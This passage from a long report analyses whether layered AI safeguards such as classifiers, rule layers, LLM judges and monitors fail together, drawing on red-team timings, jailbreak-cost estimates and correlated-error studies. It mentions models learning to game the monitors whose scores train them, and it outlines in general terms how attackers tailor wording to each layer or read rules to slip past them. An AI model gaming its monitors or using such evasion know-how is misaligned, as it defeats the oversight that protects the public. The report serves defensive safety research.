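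All seven techniques shape the model itself, so they would all belong to the first layer of the safeguards described above. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other controls on finished models, and call these controls promising because they work so differently. Their analysis is therefore a good reason not to count three training methods as three layers, but it does not show whether a classifier and an account check fail together.

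### A limit that more layers cannot lower

Between complete independence and complete dependence, some causes defeat every layer and others defeat only one. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for layered AI safeguards, gives a formula for this case. Let γ be the probability of an event that could disable all the layers at once, and let ε₁ to εₙ be the layers' failure rates when that event has not happened. If the layers are otherwise independent,

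P(all fail) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

The joint failure rate is therefore at most γ plus the product of the remaining failure rates. The shared event happens with probability γ, and in the worst case it makes every layer fail. When it doesn't happen, the ordinary product rule applies.

Suppose three classifiers each miss one harmful request in 100, and γ is one in 1,000. The product of the miss rates is one in a million, but the upper limit on joint failure is 0.001001, about a thousand times higher. Adding a fourth, equally good classifier lowers the limit only to 0.00100001, while halving γ would nearly halve it. However good the classifiers are, a developer cannot use this formula to show that fewer than one harmful request in 10,000 gets through unless γ is below one in 10,000.

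The beta-factor model from nuclear engineering leads to the same conclusion about adding channels, but it estimates how often the channels fail together, while Eslamimehr's formula gives an upper limit. He also gives a cruder limit that needs no assumption about dependence: the layers cannot all fail together more often than the best one fails, which in this example is one time in 100.

As with sensors, the formula describes an average. Once attackers have found a message that triggers the shared cause, they can send it every time, and γ for their requests is 1. Eslamimehr assumes that attackers adapt but have a limited number of attempts. He treats γ and the miss rates as quantities to measure, partly through exercises in which testers play the attacker. A γ measured on ordinary traffic would be of little use against such attackers, and one measured in an exercise would go out of date as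 they learned. The experiment in *SAGE* compares how ten models answer single prompts and does not measure how often several layers fail together.

### What AI layers have in common

Engineers can argue from physics that sunlight that dazzles a camera leaves a radar unaffected. They can rarely make such an argument for two AI safeguards, because both are often neural networks trained on similar text.

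Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes about AI systems that produce software, protect it and test it for flaws. He lists what two such systems can share:

- training data
- an ancestor model
- training methods and a vendor
- surrounding tools and instructions
- the method of checking
- the standard they check against

Buying a classifier from another company changes the vendor and perhaps the ancestor model, but both companies have probably trained on much the same public text. Ghanem says it used to be reasonable to assume that separate organisations' systems would fail independently, but it no longer is once they build on the same material. He presents his main claim, that AI systems in all three roles fail together, as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly, so his list is most useful as a guide to where to look for shared failures.

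A classifier built from the same base model as the chatbot it guards resembles a second camera. A laboratory supplier that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA is more like a radar, because its decision does not depend on the wording of a conversation. A limit on the number of attempts does not depend on wording either. But the supplier's check is useless against a cyberattack, much as radar cannot read a traffic light.

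A human reviewer can add a different kind of judgement, but only by forming a view separately. Ghanem points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict first is no longer independent of it. The controller was in a similar position when the crew of Flight 603 asked for their altitude. People who oversee automated systems also tend to trust them too much, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

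Safeguards can become dependent through training, which has no close equivalent among sensors. If a developer uses a monitor's scores to train the model, the model may learn to produce text that scores well without changing its behaviour. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which monitors became less reliable in this way. Developers can also make layers complement each other by training one classifier on the cases another misses. This would be a form of tailored diversity, but accuracy fell sharply when Gottschalk and colleagues trained image networks to avoid each other's mistakes.

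### Attacking from a keyboard

Several obstacles to attacking a car's sensors barely apply to an online model. The roadside laser that Sato and colleagues built had about five seconds to work on a passing car, but someone attacking a chatbot can work from another country and spend a week on it. Another attempt after a failure may cost a fraction of a cent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers, and it is hard to imagine a similar collection for moving cars.

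The need for coordination also protects layered AI safeguards less than it protects sensors. To fool a camera and a lidar separately, an attacker needs two devices whose effects agree in space and time. A single message reaches both the input classifier and the model without any synchronising, and the model's answer then goes to the output classifier. The message must still meet conflicting demands, because the model must be able to interpret the request but the classifiers must not flag it as harmful. The altered traffic cone was similar in that it needed no synchronising on the road but took a great deal of work to design.

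Successful messages are also easy to copy. In the cost model C = D/N + S + K + pF, an attacker on the road pays S, the cost of reaching the sensors, at every new site. For text, S and K are close to zero, so the cost per use is close to D/N plus the expected penalty, pF. Unlike the objects Zhu and colleagues used, a message does not need exact placement, but it can stop working if the developer changes the model or classifiers.

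### What the defender gains

A company that runs an online AI model has advantages that a carmaker lacks. It can link attempts to an account, slow them down after a few suspicious messages and close the account, whereas a car cannot determine who left a cone at the roadside or whether the same person tried something similar yesterday. When the company learns of an attack, it can change a classifier for all users at once. Carmakers can update software too, but usually after an attack has happened, and they must make sure the update does not make the car drive worse.

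These advantages have limits. Banned users can open new accounts unless the company checks identities. The company also has to distinguish attackers from biology students and professional safety testers, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that strict enforcement can hinder useful safety research. Eslamimehr similarly notes that a dangerous request does not prove that the person making it is dangerous. Patching works best on attacks the company has already seen, so attackers keep devising new ones and the company keeps patching them.

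AI companies can also use a stricter rule for combining the layers' results. In Eslamimehr's design, any one of the required detectors can block an answer, just as a single sensor can trigger a car's brakes when k = 1. An attacker must then beat every layer, but a car with the same rule brakes whenever any sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there. A needless refusal is seldom as dangerous as needless braking on a motorway, since the user can usually rephrase the question. Still, if four layers each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless requests, up to 2% of those requests fail, or up to two million a day for a service that handles 100 million.

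All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it has learned, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can then switch off the classifiers and cheaply undo the model's training to refuse. The developer has no accounts to close, cannot recall the copies, and cannot be sure that anyone installs a fix. Layers outside the model, such as checks on laboratory materials, remain in place.

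### When costs add and when they multiply

Suppose a system has two layers and one try in 1,000 gets past each. If attackers can work on the layers separately, they need about 1,000 tries for each, or 2,000 in total. If every try has to pass both layers and attackers can't tell which one stopped a failed try, only one try in 1,000 × 1,000 succeeds, so they need about a million. If whatever passes the first layer always passes the second, they need only about 1,000. Adding the second layer can thus multiply the attackers' work by a thousand, double it or leave it unchanged.

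With a third layer of the same strength, the total becomes 3,000 tries if attackers can tell when they have beaten one layer and keep that success while they work on the next. If they learn only whether the whole attempt worked, the total is a billion, because the tries needed for each layer multiply instead of adding.

A flaw in home Wi-Fi routers shows how easily a designer can make the number of guesses an attacker needs add up instead of multiply. Many routers let a new device join the network with an eight-digit PIN, which seems to require up to 100 million guesses. In 2011 the security researcher Stefan Viehböck pointed out that the router checked the PIN in two halves, and that its reply revealed whether the first half was right. An attacker needed at most 10,000 guesses for the first half. The last digit could be calculated from the other seven, so the second half took at most 1,000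 more, for a total of 11,000. The predictable last digit reduced the number of guesses by a factor of ten, and checking the halves separately reduced it by a further factor of about 900.

For AI safeguards, this is a reason to give the same refusal whichever layer blocks a request, and to be careful about which components become public. Attackers who have their own copy of a layer can study it without the company noticing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the similar risk that people may use downloadable models to look for weaknesses in closed ones. Real attackers also learn from their failures instead of guessing at random, so the effort they need is likely to fall somewhere between the sum and the product.

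Limits on attempts protect a system much more when the number of tries needed multiplies across layers instead of adding. Suppose a company closes an account after 50 blocked requests, and a new account costs an attacker $10. Two thousand tries then require 40 accounts and $400, while a million tries require 20,000 accounts and $200,000. Many people could afford $400, but few could afford $200,000, and opening 20,000 accounts would probably attract attention. Someone trying to fool a car faces no comparable penalty for failed attempts, except the risk of being caught at the roadside.

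### Expert hours and dollars

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures the effort needed to defeat real safeguards by asking experts to attack leading models and recording how long they take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's, about 40 times as long.

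AISI's comparison of two models is the best public evidence that extra layers make attacks harder, but it does not isolate their effect. AISI says the progress followed the addition of new layers, and lists better training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known weaknesses. Because several things changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each one contributed.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. In the first test the experts found and exploited a weakness that was already public, while in the second they had to develop a new attack. In the cost model, the 10 minutes approximate the cost of repeating an attack, and the seven hours are a development cost. If the second attack became public and the developer did not fix the weakness, the next person might need only minutes. The 40-fold increase therefore lasts only as long as the developer keeps finding published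 attacks and fixing the weaknesses they exploit.

Even the seven-hour attack took less than a day, so the scoring system for vehicle cybersecurity would give both attacks zero points for elapsed time. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. It also cautions that an answer that breaks a developer's rules may be inaccurate or unusable by a novice, so the hours measure the strength of the safeguards rather than the danger to the public.

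Protection varies greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI, puts the time needed to get past safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the difference is that developers build some classifiers for a single subject. A company can truthfully say that its model has four layers of protection even if only two respond to a particular request. The talk also describes models with published weights as 15 times easier to compromise. When AISI compared models, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). AISI thinks the effort companies put into their defenses matters most.

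By late 2025, AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less stable measure of how hard an attack is, because a task that takes a specialist all day may take someone running a program very little time. The difficulty then depends more on computing power and on how many attempts the company allows.

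A price in dollars can include those costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The estimate was less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no general method of defeating them for less than an estimated $14,000.

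The $14,000 is a lower limit, because the two models withstood that much effort without being defeated. It would deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group. An attacker who can get equally good help from any of the four models will choose the cheapest, so extra layers on Claude or GPT do not raise that attacker's costs while another model is available for less than $300. They raise costs only if the better-defended model can help with something the others can't.

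That advantage tends to be temporary, because the cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly and models with weaker safeguards eventually gain the same ability. AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models are still worthwhile because they delay cheap and widespread misuse. Governments and companies can use the delay to prepare, for example by fixing software flaws or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

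## Measurements of whether AI safeguards fail together

Dung and Mai judged which safety techniques share weaknesses, but their table doesn't measure how often two safeguards miss the same case. To measure that, researchers have to run several safeguards on the same cases and count the misses they share. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did this for software that checks an AI agent's actions before the agent takes them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did it for seven chatbot safeguards while an automated attacker tried to get past them.

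### Rules and judges

An AI agent that can use software tools might delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so companies check each action before the agent carries it out. Yang tested two kinds of check. A rule layer applies 174 fixed rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the action's text. A judge is a language model that reads the action and gives a verdict. Yang ran the rule layer and four judges on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the checks.

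The rule layer missed 13.4% of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their failures were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both. The measured share was 1.3%, or 7 actions. A second judge also missed 10.5%, so if the two judges failed independently, 1.1% would get past both. The measured share was 5.2%, or 29 actions. Adding the rule layer to a judge therefore cut the misses by a factor of eight, while adding another judge only halved them.

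Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). n is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would together miss the same share. For the two judges, g is 0.105, so n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = 1.32. For the rule layer and the judge, g is 0.119 and n is 2.06.

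Two equally accurate layers that always fail together have an n of 1. If their accuracy differs, the lowest possible n is higher. Suppose one layer misses 1% of dangerous actions, and another misses 50%, including everything the better layer misses. The weaker layer adds nothing, yet n is 1.74. Yang therefore reports the minimum n alongside each result. The minimum is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer and the judge.

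Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rule layer plus a judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the others gave between 1.3 and 1.4 layers. Yang's results fit Ghanem's earlier warning that a different vendor does not guarantee different blind spots, and Ghanem's argument that fixed, non-learned checks can restore independence for the faults they cover.

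The figure of 1.3% is weaker evidence than it seems that the rules and the judges fail independently. It is based on seven actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. The test actions also came from the project that built the rule layer. Its developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections and added rules to fill gaps they found using another. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in those two collections, but 53% in the third, which covers subjects such as cloud services.

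Pooling the three collections also hides some dependence. When Yang compared actions only within the same collection, the odds that a judge missed an action were 1.7 to 4 times as high if the rules had missed it too, depending on the judge. These differences could be due to chance, but they were all in the same direction. No pair of rules and judge met the standard for independence that Yang had set in advance. On 558 pieces of risky code from another research team, the pairs were only about halfway from complete dependence to independence.

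Yang repeated the test with fixed versions of three judges. The rule layer plus a judge still scored higher than two judges in every case, but the individual figures were less stable. One judge's misses fell from 95 to 21, largely because the earlier test had used a different version of the model.

### Why accuracy did not predict what a layer added

The four judges can form four different trios. Yang checked how many of the dangerous actions missed by each trio an extra layer would catch. Added up over the four trios, there were 98 misses to catch:

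| Extra layer | Share it misses alone | Further catches, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the remaining judge are about equally accurate, but the rule layer caught four times as many of the actions that the trios had missed. The cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but added no catches to the stack, because the trios had already caught all the additional actions those rules caught. The list of 50 patterns, which would be nearly useless on its own, added nine catches.

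A developer who improves one layer and tests it alone can therefore see real progress in that layer that does not make the system safer. The equivalent number of layers can also mislead. On the cloud collection, the extra rules lowered this number from 2.03 to 1.81 for the rule layer and one judge, although the pair missed the same two actions as before. The number fell because the rules had become more accurate, so fewer joint misses would be expected if the two layers failed independently.

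The table counts an action as missed if a layer refers it to a human reviewer. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. That judge misses 1.4% of dangerous actions if a reviewer is available to stop the ones it refers, and 9.8% otherwise. Counting referrals as catches reduces the rule layer's contribution from 86 to 31 and the remaining judge's from 22 to 21. The rule layer still contributes more, but most of its advantage disappears if reviewers stop the referred actions.

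### Do better models make the same mistakes?

Yang's judges made correlated errors even when they came from different companies, and larger studies of language models have found the same pattern. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they differed in developer and design.

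This measure needs care when applied to safeguards because it shows how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A check that can only allow or block can miss a dangerous action only by allowing it, so two such checks that both miss it always agree.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader measure, which compares models' agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82%. If they instead match on 91%, their agreement is halfway between 82% and 100%, and a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The paper's version also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and their confidence in each answer.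 Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

If that trend continues, upgrading both a company's chatbot and the model that monitors it could make each more accurate but cause their remaining mistakes to overlap more. However, both studies used multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning, and neither tested safeguards.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this similarity reflects the models themselves. When they reanalysed the kind of data Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, questions in it look hard, and the calculation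 attributes the shared failures to difficulty. Jo and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right.

A company can count how often two safeguards miss the same request without knowing why they do. Eckhardt and Lee showed for software that cases that are hard for every program are enough to make failures coincide. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. Replacing one safeguard's model may help if both models share a quirk of training, but probably won't if the request is hard for any language model. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures of programs written by AI agents to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

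More recent models show the same pattern when used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a much weaker downloadable one was only 0.07.

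That makes weak models seem like useful partners, but their lower accuracy offsets some of the benefit. On the general test, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, while a panel of six leading models and five weaker ones was right 91.5% of the time. On a test about the safety of answers, where the leading models were only 71% accurate, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three-model vote. The difference is about ten questions out of 300, which is weak evidence for mixing strong and weak judges.

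Researchers who study panels of judges often use another effective number, which should not be confused with Yang's. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. The average correlation between them was 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. That figure measures how much the judges' average verdict would vary by chance. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Yang's formula, applied to those joint failures, gives 2.6 layers. The two numbers happen to be close here, but only Yang's depends directly on how often every judge fails.

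That difference matters for a stack in which any layer can block a request, because harm requires every layer to miss it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all gave wrong answers on 16 of 480 questions. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted far fewer. Sixteen cases are too few to measure the gap precisely, but they are a reason not to estimate a large stack's failures from its pairs.

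### Three questions about an attacked system

Yang, Kim and the others gave every model the same fixed set of cases. An attacker can change the wording to suit each safeguard, which makes it harder to define what failing together means. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Are the same harmful requests vulnerable when the attacker can tailor the wording to each safeguard?
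- Do two safeguards fail on exactly the same input?
- How much gets through when the attacker faces the assembled stack?

One wording of a request might get past the first safeguard but be caught by the second, while another wording does the reverse. Both safeguards are then vulnerable on that request, but together they could still block it. The product rule concerns failures on the same input, so a test of it has to measure how often the same wording gets past both safeguards.

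The seven safeguards included a guard model trained to recognise harmful text, two detectors that read the chatbot's internal activity, and a text check that uses no neural network. Alotaibi and Ahmed used them to protect Vicuna, a small downloadable model, and attacked each safeguard with 100 harmful requests. They ran each attack three times because its success depends partly on chance.

With no safeguards in place, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The results of two runs against the unprotected model had an average correlation of 0.62 across requests. The correlation between two safeguards' failures has to exceed this repeat-attack baseline before anyone can attribute their shared failures to the safeguards themselves.

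No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more than the baseline. Excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the baseline, which is less than the 0.094 spread among the three estimates of the baseline. Without the baseline, a researcher might have concluded that all these safeguards shared a weakness.

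Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests, since some succeed against the chatbot far more easily than others. Once Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore can't tie the safeguards' joint failures to particular combinations of safeguards, but this doesn't mean the safeguards were independent. Yang found a similar limit with the judges, where difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it.

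Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 attacking inputs, in a test that they ran only once. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1.00 because neither blocked anything, so the chatbot gave the same answers as it would have with no safeguard. Two others blocked only 7 and 30 of the 800 inputs. A correlation between safeguards that do nothing is not proof of a shared flaw and reveals little about how they work. Comparing each safeguard with the unprotected chatbot makes this problem obvious.

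### What the assembled stack let through

When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked all seven safeguards together, 2% of attacks got through, compared with 3% for the guard model alone. That difference is too small to measure reliably. Without the guard model, the other six let through 57%. The strongest of those six let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five brought only a modest improvement.

When each of the six safeguards was attacked separately, all six failed on the same 47% of requests. That figure is too low as a prediction of how often an attack on all six together succeeds. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, some of which change the text that later ones receive. Random variation between runs of the attack may explain much of it. With no safeguards, two runs that each succeed 74% of the time, with a correlation of 0.62, will both succeed on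 the same request only 67% of the time (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). A prediction made this way would therefore be too low even for safeguards that did nothing. For three of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked, the prediction was 65% to 67% and the measured rate was 72% to 76%.

Interactions between safeguards are clearer in the results for harmless requests. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, the chatbot refused 60 of 100 harmless requests under at least one of them. With the safeguards combined, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused under any single safeguard. With no safeguards, it refused eight. On another set of harmless requests, the combined stack refused 398 of 400. Its low rate of successful attacks therefore comes from a system that few customers would tolerate.

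### How much depends on the attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the experiment with another automated attack, which made about a thirtieth as many attempts. As expected with fewer attempts, it succeeded less often against six of the safeguards, but its breach rate against the guard model rose from 0.03 to 0.19. A company that had tested only the original attack would have underestimated how often the second could breach the guard model, its best safeguard, by a factor of six.

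The comparison between pairs gave the same result under the new attack, with no pair measurably exceeding the baseline. On Llama 2, a small model that refuses much more readily, the original attack succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the three estimates of the baseline ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, so the comparison was too unstable to show anything. The method works only when safeguards fail fairly often, so it is least informative about the strong safeguards that a company would most like to measure. Both chatbots are also small and old, and a commercial system may behave quite differently.

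The labels are also uncertain. A language model classified each answer as harmful or not, and when it graded the same answer twice, its verdict changed 4.7% of the time. One author graded 618 answers without seeing the model's verdicts. Even among the 80 on which the model had been consistent, the author's verdict differed from the model's on 17. Errors of this size can't explain the difference between 3% and 74%, but they matter for small differences between pairs. Replacing the model's labels with the author's where available lowered the baseline to 0.59 and left no pair above it, so the main conclusion still holds.

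Yang's labels have a different weakness. For the cloud collection, a human relabelled 224 actions, and the project dropped the 31 where the new label disagreed with the original. The remaining cases have a clear answer, but real agents also propose actions that careful people would disagree about.

### Cases that both layers miss

Yang's study gives stronger evidence for mixing kinds of safeguard. When nobody has tailored an action to the defense, as with an agent's own mistakes, adding a layer of rules to a judge helps much more than adding another judge, provided the rules cover the subject. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results are less encouraging, because being different did not help a safeguard when the attacker could adapt to it. Their check without a neural network differed most from the others, yet it blocked almost nothing when Vicuna was attacked. Another filter blocked every input from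 one type of attack and none from a second type.

An attacker could do the same to Yang's rules by reading them and wording every dangerous action so that no rule matches. The rules would then miss 100% of dangerous actions, and if the judge still missed 10.5%, the two together would also miss 10.5%. The product rule would still give the right answer, 1 × 0.105, but the rules would no longer provide any protection. Near-independent failures did not protect the car in the road test by Zhu and colleagues either.

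The rule layer and the judge both missed the same seven of the 560 dangerous actions. An attacker can choose which action to try and needs only one that both layers miss, so they may not have to defeat the rules in general. The correlation between the two layers was close to zero even with those seven actions included. Yang warns companies not to treat a score near 2 as protection against someone who looks for such cases.
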